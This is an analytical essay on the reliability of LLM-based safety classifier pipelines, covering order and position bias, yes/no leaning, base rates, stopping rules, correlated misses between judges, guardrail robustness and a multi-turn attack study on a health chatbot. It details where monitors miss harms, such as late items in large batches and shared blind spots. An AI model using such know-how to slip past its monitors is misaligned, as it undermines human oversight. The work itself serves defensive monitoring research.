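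The evidence conflicts on whether asking a yes-or-no question limits position bias. Wang and colleagues found that going from five labels to two in a small Qwen model cut the share of answers that changed when the label order was reversed by 17 percentage points. But Xu and colleagues found that five of their six judges had a stronger preference for particular positions with two options than with five.

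Some of the most worrying figures come from judges that compare two answers and pick the better one. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76% of pairs when the two answers were swapped. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. People were inconsistent on about a third of pairs in complex tasks. Safety classifiers usually judge one transcript at a time, so these rates shouldn't carry over to them.

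Option order also affects typed decision models. Khan and Logesh (2026), in *Maya a1*, presented 951 multiple-choice questions to Laya with the options in several orders, and Laya changed its answer to 25.8% of them. Changes were more common when Laya was less confident, affecting 54% of questions in the least confident third and 8% in the most confident third. A pipeline that escalates uncertain cases would therefore send many of the order-dependent verdicts to the next stage, but not those in the most confident third.

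### Fresh contexts and hidden verdicts

The simplest way to keep earlier answers from influencing the judge is to start a new conversation for each question. It is less clear whether this makes the verdicts more accurate. Temkit recommends a fresh context for important judgments, but the experiments use fresh contexts only as the baseline. They measure how far other verdicts move from that baseline without checking which verdicts are right.

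Some evidence favors judging items together. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025) asked three models from 2024 to judge how relevant text passages were to a search query, either one passage per call or many. With a single judgment per passage, the two approaches did about equally well on lists of 30. When the researchers averaged 15 judgments per passage and shuffled the batches each time, batching did better. On legal searches, averaging raised GPT-4o's score on a measure that combines precision and recall from 32% to 41% with separate calls, and from 30% to 45% with shuffled batches of 30.

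Seeing other passages may have helped the models judge how relevant each one was, but the benefit depended on batch size. In batches of 90, the models' scores for passages near the end barely separated relevant from irrelevant ones. A company that put 90 transcripts into one call could miss harmful ones near the end just because of their position.

Korikov and colleagues put many items into one call, not many questions about one item. None of these studies compares asking several safety questions in one context with asking the same questions in separate contexts, so how much separation improves accuracy is unknown. I'd still default to separate contexts for questions that don't depend on each other, mainly because a mistake in one answer then can't spread to the next.

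Asking several questions can also take less computation than it seems, because if the prompt puts the transcript before the question, a server can process the transcript once and reuse that work for every question. In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) arrange their prompts this way and found that the reuse avoids most of the extra computation of asking the same question with different option orders. The saving should be similar for different questions about one long transcript, since the transcript makes up most of the input.

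The evidence for hiding an earlier stage's verdict is stronger, because the marketing-message experiment compared both versions with human labels. GPT-4.1 was more accurate without the wrong label in both groups. It is still unclear how much accuracy a company would lose by also hiding correct labels. In a cascade that escalates only flagged transcripts, it would lose none, because every escalated transcript has the same label.

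### Rotating the options

To remove a preference for particular places, a company can ask the same question with the options in several orders and average the results. Zhang and colleagues do this with AnyJev, a method for reading option probabilities from ordinary open language models. Suppose the model's log-probability for option i in place j is

log p = cᵢ + bⱼ − Z,

where cᵢ is how well the option fits the text, bⱼ is the advantage of the place, and Z is a constant for that ordering which makes the probabilities add up to 1. With K options, K rotations put every option in every place exactly once. Each option therefore collects the same total from the b terms, and the average ranks the options by c alone.

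| | 20 banking requests | 20 newsgroup topics | Prompt injection, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by reversing the list, one order | 32.8% | 33.4% | 18.0% |
| Same, averaged over all rotations | 13.8% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Accuracy, one order | 66.5% | 60.9% | 72.0% |
| Accuracy, averaged over all rotations | 73.7% | 66.8% | 73.3% |

The figures are averages over 11 models for the first two tasks and eight for the third, which asks whether a text tries to hijack an AI system with hidden instructions. On both 20-option tasks, rotation reduced order dependence and raised accuracy in every model. The remaining changes show the formula is only approximate. Rotation keeps the same options next to each other, except at the two ends of the list, and an option's neighbors seem to matter.

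The method guarantees the 0% for prompt injection. With two options, the two rotations are the original list and its reverse, so the average is the same whichever list the caller starts with. Rotation didn't reliably improve accuracy on that task or on a public test with two to six options per question, where accuracy changed by 0.6 points and the interval included zero. A judge can give the same wrong answer in every order, so consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy.

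Rotating 20 options takes 20 readings of the question, but a company may not need them all. On an 18-option task, Zhang and colleagues stopped as soon as the leading option was far enough ahead. This took 7.3 readings on average and gave the same answer as all 18 in 98.7% of cases. Xu and colleagues found that using ten orderings improved agreement with human ratings, and that three orderings achieved 70% of that improvement. Repeating one order ten times achieved only 8%, so the improvement came mainly from varying the order.

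Training can make the extra readings unnecessary. When Khan and Logesh trained Laya further on questions with shuffled options, the share of answers that changed with option order fell from 25.8% to 7.2%. Training on the same data without shuffling lowered it to 11.4%, so much of the improvement came from the extra data. A layout that stops the options from influencing each other lowered it to 0.5%, and accuracy was about the same as after shuffled training. That layout requires retraining. When Zhang and colleagues applied a similar one to an ordinary model without retraining it, accuracy on the 18-option task fell from 63% to 4%, which is below chance.

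Rotation isn't suitable for first-match labeling. If "sabotage?" comes before "ordinary mistake?" because sabotage matters more, swapping them would change the correct label. A company can avoid this by asking both questions in separate calls or in varying order, then using ordinary code to apply the priority to the finished answers. However, this loses the computation saved by stopping early.

### Telling the judge to ignore it

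A warning in the prompt is easy to add, but the results are inconsistent. Kapetanovic and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. On the 219 marketing messages that the old classifier had labeled correctly, the warned judge's accuracy was 74.4% both with and without the wrong label. On the 222 messages that the old classifier had labeled incorrectly, the warned judge corrected 29.7% without a label and 22.5% with the wrong one. The wrong label still lowered the correction rate, though the warned judge did about as well with it as the unwarned judge did without it.

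The warning failed on the one text where it was tested with numerical scores. The earlier score lowered the new one by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking the model to reason through each criterion first increased the drop to 0.63 points.

Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options also failed in Xu and colleagues' tests, where 99% of the bias remained. Giving the judge two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. Wang and colleagues tried two statistical corrections for position bias on a small model, and neither reduced the number of labels that changed. A company that can remove an irrelevant verdict from the prompt should do so before relying on a warning.

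### The experiment on a whole pipeline

None of these studies reorders the questions or stages of a whole safety pipeline and measures recall on rare harms. Most test general writing, code, search results or sentiment, and all the models they test are older than the strongest models of late 2026. The results make it likely that order changes some verdicts, especially on borderline cases, but a company can't use them to estimate how many harmful transcripts its own pipeline misses because of order.

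A company could test for order effects fairly easily by putting a collection of transcripts with known harms through the pipeline three times: with the usual order of questions, with that order reversed, and with every question in a fresh context. It should switch off early exits and record all the answers. If the answers stay the same but the final label would differ with early exits on, the stopping rule is responsible. If the answers change, the judge is sensitive to order. A second run in the usual order would show how many answers change by chance.

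The collection would need several hundred harmful transcripts. With 100, a measured recall of 90% has a margin of error of about plus or minus six points, so a five-point loss could go undetected.

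## Do verdicts drift toward the common harmless label?

A classifier can give rare harms the common "harmless" label even when the order of the questions is not the cause. There are three other possible causes, each with its own remedy: "harmless" may be the most probable answer given the evidence so far, the model may be biased toward certain answers whatever the transcript contains, or the stopping rule may end the process before there is enough evidence.

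### Weak evidence of a rare harm

Bayes' rule gives the probability of harm after new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence appears in harmful transcripts than in harmless ones. In the invented million transcripts, the odds of harm start at 1 to 9,999. Stage one flags 95% of harmful transcripts and 5% of harmless ones, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 19 and raises the probability of harm from 0.01% to about 0.19%. A second flag, from stage two, has a ratio of 90 and raises the probability to about 15%. "Harmless" is still the better guess for a transcript that both classifiers flagged, so a judge that always gave the more probable label would never flag anything.

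That judge isn't biased. It makes correct use of the base rate, and a judge that ignored the base rate would swamp the reviewers with false alarms. The mistake is to close a case just because "harmless" is more probable. The earlier cutoff for flagging applies to reviews too. If c is the cost of a needless review and m is the cost of a miss, a transcript with a probability p of being harmful is worth reviewing when

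p > c / (c + m).

If the reviewer would recognize only 90% of harms, the company should multiply m by 0.9. Combining the cutoff with Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence has to be at a base rate of one in 10,000:

| A miss is as bad as | Review when p exceeds | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 needless review | 50% | 9,999 |
| 100 needless reviews | about 1% | about 100 |
| 1,000 needless reviews | about 0.1% | about 10 |
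| 10,000 needless reviews | about 0.01% | about 1 |

In the third row, a flag from stage one is enough to justify a review. In the last row, an unread transcript is already at the cutoff, so any sign of harm justifies one. The right row depends on the reviewer, because c is tiny for a second classifier but not for a human.

Weak evidence can also add up. Suppose sabotage tends to leave four traces, each 20 times as common in sabotaged transcripts as in innocent ones, and the traces are otherwise independent. One trace raises the probability of sabotage to 0.2%, two to 4%, three to 44% and four to 94%. A pipeline that checks for one trace at a time and stops whenever "harmless" is more probable would label the transcript harmless after the first trace and never find the other three.

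The base rate also changes what a score means. If a classifier's probabilities are calibrated on a test set where half the transcripts are harmful, a score of 0.99 means the odds are 99 to 1 that a transcript in that set is harmful. In live traffic with one harmful transcript in 10,000, the same evidence gives odds of 99 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1%, which is still ten times the 0.1% cutoff. But a company that corrects for rarity twice, for example by telling the judge that harm is rare and then also adjusting its scores, could get a probability of about one in a million and close the case.

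### Answers that a model prefers

A model can lean toward an answer before it has read anything relevant. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues showed this with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). They gave it examples of film reviews labeled "Positive" or "Negative", followed by the text "N/A" in place of a new review. A model with no preference would have given each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

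Zhao and colleagues identified several causes of such preferences, two of which could easily affect a safety judge. Majority-label bias is a preference for answers that are common in the prompt's examples. On a factual-knowledge test with four examples per prompt, 50.2% of a small GPT-3 model's answers repeated one of the example answers, although only 24.7% should have. Common-token bias is a preference for words common in the training text. On a test with equal numbers of texts from 14 categories, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

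If a company fills the judge's prompt with realistic examples, most will be harmless, which could trigger majority-label bias. "Mistake" is also a much more common word than "sabotage", which could bias verdicts in the same direction.

To correct for these preferences, Zhao and colleagues divided each answer's probability by its probability when the input was "N/A" (in practice, an average over three empty or meaningless inputs), then rescaled the results to add up to 1. For example, if a review gets 55% for "Positive" and 45% for "Negative", dividing by the "N/A" probabilities of 0.618 and 0.382 gives 0.89 and 1.18. The corrected probability of "Positive" is then 43%, so the verdict changes to "Negative". The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

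This correction assumes that a meaningless input should get equal scores for every answer, so it also removes any adjustment for a harm's rarity from the model's scores. A company that uses it has to restore the real base rate before comparing the result with a cost-based cutoff.

GPT-3 is long out of date, but newer models also have preferences. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on 14,320 yes-or-no questions about words such as "probably" and "might". One type of question states that someone might be at a party and asks whether it is true that the person will probably be there. The correct answer is "no". Other questions are negated, as in "Is it false that…?", which reverses the correct answer. Hasan and colleagues measured each model's preference as

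lean = accuracy when "yes" is correct − accuracy when "no" is correct.

A model that always answers "yes" has a lean of +100 points, and one that always answers "no" has a lean of −100. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50% on both kinds of question. The last column of the table shows the lean on questions without negation, calculated with the same formula from the accuracies that Hasan and colleagues report.

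| Model | Lean on all questions | Lean on questions without negation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −25 | +2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +10 | +35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −34 | −22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −20 | 0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | +84 | +97 |

Hasan and colleagues describe these preferences as fixed, which fits the smallest Qwen model but not some stronger models. Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B have almost no preference on questions without negation. Their preference for "no" comes mainly from negated questions where the right answer is "yes", which they often get wrong. But even on questions without negation, only 10 of the 29 models scored above 50% on both kinds of answer, so negation doesn't fully explain the preferences.

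The form of the negation can reverse a model's preference between "yes" and "no". Opus 4.7 answered "yes" to 10% of questions with openings such as "Is it incorrect that…?" and to 66.4% of matching questions with openings such as "Is it not correct that…?". Its accuracy fell from 78.1% to 20.8%. Part of that drop may come from ambiguity, because people often use "Is it not correct that…?" to invite agreement. A safety question such as "Did the agent not report the failure?" is ambiguous in the same way and is best avoided.

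The models mostly answered without reasoning first, and the test did not include the strongest models of late 2026. A judge that reasons through a transcript may be less biased. But the size and direction of the bias varied so much between models that a company can't assume a new judge will have the same bias as the old one.

### Leaning toward "no"

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests. Five models classified legal texts, and Braun varied only the form of the question. One version offered two named answers, for example "valid" or "void", while another asked "Is this clause valid?" and allowed only "yes" or "no". On the English texts, the models chose the negative answer 31% to 203% more often with the yes-or-no version. GPT-4o's share of negative answers rose from 37% to 63%.

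If "yes" means harmful, a wrong "no" is a missed harm. The equivalent error in Braun is a false negative, where the model gave the negative answer when the positive one was correct. False negatives rose in all five models, by 12% to 330%. Correct negative answers also increased, so accuracy did not always fall. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

Braun concludes that the models prefer the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. When the question was "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", "no" meant that the clause was valid. GPT-4o answered "no" 1,476 times, but it had chosen the equivalent answer 2,129 times when the options had names. The other four models also said "no" less often than their earlier choices would imply. Braun instead compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the models had chosen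 the opposite option. The models may have been rejecting the claim in the question or partly ignoring the word "disagree". For a plain question such as "Did the agent deceive the user?", either a preference for "no" or a tendency to reject the claim would lead to more misses.

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 13 moral dilemmas to four language models and 285 people, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost. The models, unlike the people, tended to answer "no" both to a question and to a logically equivalent version in which "yes" would have given the same advice, so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The models also favored inaction more strongly than people did, but that is a separate bias, because doing nothing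 can be the "yes" answer in one wording and the "no" answer in another.

In a further experiment, the version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned as a chatbot preferred "no", but the version without this fine-tuning did not. Neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The preference may therefore come from how companies train chatbots. If so, it would also affect a general-purpose chatbot used as a safety judge.

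The effect of a preference for "no" on safety depends on the question. It leads to missed deception when the question is "Did the agent deceive the user?" and to false alarms when the question is "Is this comment appropriate?" In VERA-MH, the best rating requires a "no" to every question under a heading, so the same preference would make chatbots look safer than they are. The models in Temkit's *AMEL* moved toward "yes" after judging other items, so a shift toward "no" can't be assumed.

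When deception is rare, a classifier's preference for "no" causes far more errors under some wordings than others. Suppose 100 of a million transcripts contain deception, and the preference turns 5% of correct "yes" answers into "no". Asking "Did the agent deceive the user?" makes a company miss 5 more deceptive transcripts, while asking "Was the agent honest with the user?" gives it about 50,000 more false alarms. A company that chooses the wording with the highest accuracy on live traffic will therefore choose the first question, which hides the effect of the preference among missed cases of deception.

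Asking both questions in separate calls would expose some of these errors. A judge that answers "no" to both has contradicted itself, and a program can escalate the transcript. This doubles the number of calls. It also doesn't help when the judge fails to notice the deception, because the judge will then call the agent honest in both answers.

### Stopping before the first question

Some pipelines stop once one answer is probable enough. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a system that sends a yes-or-no case to one language model at a time and updates the probability of each answer with Bayes' rule. The system stops when either answer has a probability of at least 1 − α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of error. Difficult cases therefore get more model calls than easy ones, which may need only one.

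With a rare harm, this rule can stop before the first call. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the probability of "harmless" starts at 99.99%. If α is 0.01, the rule requires only 99%, so it labels every transcript harmless without making a call. The error rate is 0.01%, which meets the rule's guarantee of less than 1%, but recall is zero. Li and colleagues note that the system makes no calls if the starting probability already meets the requirement, and they limit their analysis to cases where α is smaller than the starting probability of either answer.

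A smaller α only partly solves the problem. Suppose the company sets α to 0.00005 and repeatedly runs a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, with independent answers. One "no" at the start lowers the probability of harm to about 0.001%, which is enough to stop, while stopping with the label "harmful" would take five "yes" answers in a row. The rule therefore labels 10% of harmful transcripts harmless after the first call, so its recall can't exceed 90%, however many calls it allows for the others.

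The company can instead limit misses separately from false alarms, using the sequential probability ratio test that Abraham Wald introduced in 1945 and that Li and colleagues build on. To keep misses below about 5%, the test labels a transcript harmless only when the combined likelihood ratio of the answers falls to about 0.05. A "no" from the classifier in this example has a ratio of about 0.1, so one isn't enough, but two bring the combined ratio down to about 0.01. This limit on misses holds regardless of the base rate. However, the test requires at least two calls for nearly every transcript, and combining the ratios this way assumes that the answers are independent, which is optimistic when the same model reads the same transcript twice.

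Li and colleagues also prove that, as α approaches zero, a system that switches between at most two models can come close to the lowest possible cost. The proof assumes that the company knows each model's accuracy on harmful and harmless cases and that the answers are independent given the true label. Under these assumptions, a short screening pipeline isn't necessarily bad, as long as its stopping rule requires enough evidence.

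A single model can also stop partway through its computation. The language models in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) can answer after any layer. They stop as soon as the probability of the most likely answer passes a threshold, which is a common exit rule. With a threshold of 0.9, such a model would stop and answer "harmless" for a transcript with an 8% probability of harm. If a miss were as bad as 1,000 needless reviews, the model should stop and answer "harmless" only when the probability of that answer is at least 99.9%. Google's cyberattack cascade avoids this problem by using separate thresholds for its two exits.

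Stopping early can also improve accuracy. Wynn and colleagues gave models prompts with misleading examples, such as mislabeled ones, and found that the later layers often made the answers worse. Their method chooses an exit threshold that limits the average loss in accuracy relative to using no examples. But an average limit gives little protection to a rare class. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 is harmful and the company accepts a loss of one percentage point. A threshold that misses every harmful transcript would use at most a hundredth of that allowance. To protect rare harms, the company would have to set the limit on harmful transcripts alone, which requires enough labeled examples.

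### Rare targets and human searchers

People also miss targets more often when the targets are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described this low-prevalence effect in 2005, and others have since found it in many kinds of visual search. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%.

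Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, where about 1% of cases had cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports an even larger difference among players of a baggage-screening game.

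| Searchers | How common the targets were | Share of targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the clinic | about 1% of cases | 30% |
| Radiologists in the laboratory | 50% of cases | 12% |
| Game players, very rare items | below 0.15% | 73% |
| Game players, more common items | above 1% | 8% |

Neither comparison completely isolates the effect of rarity. The radiologists knew they were in a study when they read the laboratory set. The game's rare items were different objects from its common ones, so some may have been harder to recognize. Still, the radiologists read the same mammograms in both settings, so the images are unlikely to explain the difference between them.

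Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People could distinguish targets from other items about as well as before, but they needed more evidence before they reported one. The average shift in this threshold was 1.8 standard deviations, although small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the published average may be too high. The shift was larger when people learned after each item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms correct "nothing there" answers, so people may learn to expect no target.

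Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls and occasionally asked them whether they had been thinking about the task. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. Mind wandering explained most of the low-prevalence effect in most of their analyses.

Little of this should carry over to a language model that reads each transcript in a fresh context. It doesn't remember earlier transcripts, gets no feedback between them and can't become bored. The rarity of harmful transcripts could still affect its verdicts through the training data or the examples in its prompt, or through earlier verdicts if it handles many transcripts in one conversation. In Temkit's experiment, which comes close to testing the last possibility, a history of mostly "no" answers made later "no" answers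 less common.

The low-prevalence effect in humans matters more for the people around the pipeline. Reviewers of the invented cascade's final flags find harm in about one transcript in seven, so they have less reason to expect a transcript to be harmless than someone who reads unfiltered traffic. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect is hard to reduce, so a company can't rely on telling reviewers to concentrate.

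For people who label training data, rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted borderline items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include items in it they would earlier have left out. Annotators who rarely see real harm and get no feedback might therefore start calling milder transcripts harmful, and a classifier trained on their labels could learn the broader definition.

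## Do the stages miss the same cases?

Nearly every calculation for the invented cascade has assumed that the two stages' errors are independent. Medical researchers often assume the same about pairs of diagnostic tests. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, they do so because independence simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers usually don't report how one test's errors relate to another's. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls independence a strong assumption.

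Real tests can miss more or fewer of the same cases than they would if their misses were independent. A PCR test detects a current COVID-19 infection. An antibody test can miss that infection at first because antibodies can take weeks to develop, and by then the PCR test is likely to be negative. The two tests therefore tend to miss different patients. Two safety classifiers trained on similar examples seem more likely to miss the same transcripts.

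### Recall when misses overlap

Stage one of the cascade misses 5% of harmful transcripts, and stage two would miss 10% if it read all of them. Let m be the share that both would miss. Then

recall if both stages must flag = 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 + m = 85% + m

recall if either stage may flag = 1 − m.

The first formula adds m back because subtracting both miss rates counts the shared misses twice. The value of m can range from zero, if the stages never miss the same transcript, to 5%, if stage two misses everything stage one misses.

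| | No shared misses | Independent errors | Full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall if both must flag | 85% | 85.5% | 90% |
| Recall if either may flag | 100% | 99.5% | 95% |
| Stage two's recall on transcripts that stage one flagged | 89.5% | 90% | 94.7% |
| Stage two's recall on transcripts that stage one cleared | 100% | 90% | 0% |

Shared misses therefore raise recall slightly in a strict cascade, where both stages have to flag a transcript. A transcript that stage one misses is already lost, so a second miss at stage two does no further harm. But shared misses remove the benefit of a parallel second opinion, where a flag from either stage is enough. With full overlap, stage two catches none of the five harmful transcripts that stage one missed, and recall stays at 95%.

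*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medicine. When two tests depend positively on each other, the second has higher recall among people who tested positive on the first and lower recall among those who tested negative.

This affects every proposal to recheck transcripts that left a pipeline early, such as asking "sabotage?" again about those labeled "ordinary mistake". A company that measured stage two's recall only on escalated transcripts could badly overestimate how much a recheck would find. In this example, the recheck would find nothing if that recall was 94.7%, even though 94.7% looks better than 89.5%.

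Letting either stage flag a transcript also takes more compute, about 20 units per transcript instead of 2, because stage two has to read the 95% of transcripts that stage one clears. If the stages' errors were independent, the pipeline would raise nearly 59,500 false alarms instead of 500.

### Shared false alarms

In a strict cascade, overlap between the stages' errors does much more damage through false alarms than through misses. If the two stages never wrongly flag the same harmless transcript, the cascade raises no false alarms. If their errors are independent, it raises about 500, and precision is about 15%. If stage one wrongly flags everything that stage two wrongly flags, it raises 9,999, and precision falls to under 1%.

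Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, derive what happens when one judge copies another. In their example, 5% of attempted attacks on an AI system succeed. A scorer flags 90% of the successful attacks and 30% of the failed ones, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 3, and only 14% of the flagged attacks really succeeded. A second judge reads the flagged attempts and confirms 85% of the successes and 10% of the failures, a ratio of 8.5. If the two judges' errors are independent, the ratios multiply:

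odds after both flags = (5 / 95) × 3 × 8.5 = 1.34,

which is a precision of 57%.

If the second judge always copies the first, it confirms every flag, right or wrong. After a first flag, the probability of a second is then 1 whether the attack succeeded or failed, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and precision stays at 14%. This calculation doesn't measure how often judges copy each other.

Even a little copying does a lot of damage when false alarms are supposed to be rare. Suppose stage two of the invented cascade repeats stage one's verdict on a random 10% of the transcripts it reads and judges the rest independently. Its likelihood ratio is then

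(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.90) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.91 / 0.109 = 8.3

instead of 90. False alarms rise from about 500 to about 5,450, and precision falls below 2%. Recall rises by about a point, so a company that tracked only recall would see an improvement.

### How often judges fail together

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured shared misses on 560 harmful actions by AI agents, such as exposing passwords or destroying data. Four LLM judges and a set of 174 text-matching rules each assessed every action. Yang treats them as parallel checks, so an action gets through only if every check misses it.

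| Pair | Miss rates separately | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges, Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and the Opus judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The Opus judge missed 59 harmful actions. Haiku caught 30 of them and the rules caught 52, even though the rules missed more actions overall. A DeepSeek judge shared misses with the Claude and OpenAI judges about as strongly as the Claude judges did with each other, so choosing a judge from another company didn't reduce the overlap.

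A check's own accuracy was also a poor guide to what it would add to the other checks. Yang tried extra rules for cloud services, which cut the rules' misses by a fifth, but the extra rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

The result for the rules needs some caution because Yang's project produced both the rules and the test actions, and its team had tuned or patched the rules using two of the three collections. On the third, which covered cloud services and similar systems, the original rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions. A check that misses half of all harms can't catch many of those another check misses, even if their errors are independent. On risky code collected by another team, the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' was about halfway between the level expected under independence and full overlap. Yang found no detectable link in the main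 data but did not establish independence. The tests also didn't include an attacker trying to evade the checks.

The results also depend on what happens to uncertain cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 returned "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a reviewer stops all of those actions, but 9.8% if nobody reads them. Counting "review" as a catch therefore made this judge look more accurate and less likely to share misses with the other judges.

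Two studies of other tasks suggest that LLM judges often err on the same cases. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means identical errors. On pairs from a safety dataset, it was 0.60. On the general dataset, the correlation between a leading model and a small open model was only 0.07.

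Adding weaker but more independent judges had mixed results. On the general dataset, a majority vote of those three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a panel of 11 leading and open models. On the safety dataset, the larger panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%, but that test had only 300 pairs.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes from the number of judges, n, and the average correlation between their errors, ρ:

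effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives about 2.2. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some shared "errors" may be readings that many people would accept. Even so, the panel beat its best member on only one of the three datasets, by a negligible 0.2 points.

### Combining different kinds of classifiers

Yang's rules and judges miss different actions, perhaps because the rules match patterns in text while the judges interpret it. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar difference between Anthropic's linear probe, which reads the guarded model's activations, and external classifiers, which read the text. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe combined with the better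 external classifier let through the fewest attacks, clearly fewer than the two external classifiers combined.

All of these classifiers learned from the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from what the probe reads. But a correlation between scores doesn't measure how many attacks both classifiers miss. Cunningham and colleagues also chose each pair's weights using the same attacks they evaluated it on, which makes the combinations look better than they would on new attacks. Equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair, so this probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

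In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), adding a language-model monitor to an activation probe improved the results even when the monitor alone was worse than the probe. That would be unlikely if the monitor failed wherever the probe did.

### What an average can hide

Suppose 90 of the 100 harmful transcripts contain familiar harms, which stage one catches 99% of the time, and 10 contain unfamiliar ones, which it catches 59% of the time. Overall recall is

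(90 × 0.99 + 10 × 0.59) / 100 = 95%.

The company would see the same 95% as before, while stage one missed about four in ten of the unfamiliar harms.

Uneven recall can also make two classifiers' misses overlap without either influencing the other. Suppose a second classifier has the same recall on each group, and the two classifiers' errors are independent within each group. Then the share of harmful transcripts that both miss is

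0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.7%.

Multiplying the overall miss rates gives 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which is too low by a factor of nearly seven. Almost all the shared misses are unfamiliar harms. In Yang's data, such differences in difficulty explain 32% to 62% of the judges' excess shared misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted "review". The rest may have another cause or may reflect difficulty those measures didn't capture.

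Published tests of guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen prompts or responses, show large gaps of this kind. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. Its combined accuracy of about 85% obscures this gap. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points on the new prompts, though its overall accuracy was lower than Qwen3Guard-8B's. The new prompts used professional framing to make requests look legitimate, so they may have been harder as well as less familiar.

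Results also vary by type of harm. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guardrail models against the safety policies of online platforms. On Instagram's policies, the models' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Across social media, the models missed about half of the harmful content (average recall 47.9%), though most of their flags were correct (average precision 70.1%).

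### When a harm gets the wrong label

Two LLM judges can be useful together when one is much stronger on a particular kind of harm. In *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini sorted patients' questions into five kinds of harm or "benign". It labeled 25 of 464 harmful questions benign, a miss rate of 5.4%. That average hid a weakness on health misinformation, where it missed 22 of 80 questions (27.5%). Its miss rate on every other kind of harm was at most 2.2%. Claude Sonnet put 77 of the same 80 questions in the right category, so it must have caught at least 19 of the 22 that GPT-4.1-mini missed.

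Sheoran and Hao then extended the conversations to four turns. After each answer, an attacking model wrote a new message to push the chatbot toward unsafe advice, for example by claiming an emergency or medical training. The classifier relabeled the whole conversation at each turn.

| Turn | Correct category | Wrong kind of harm | Labeled benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 62.4% | 30.5% | 7.1% |
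| 3 | 52.8% | 44.6% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 50.0% | 1.5% |

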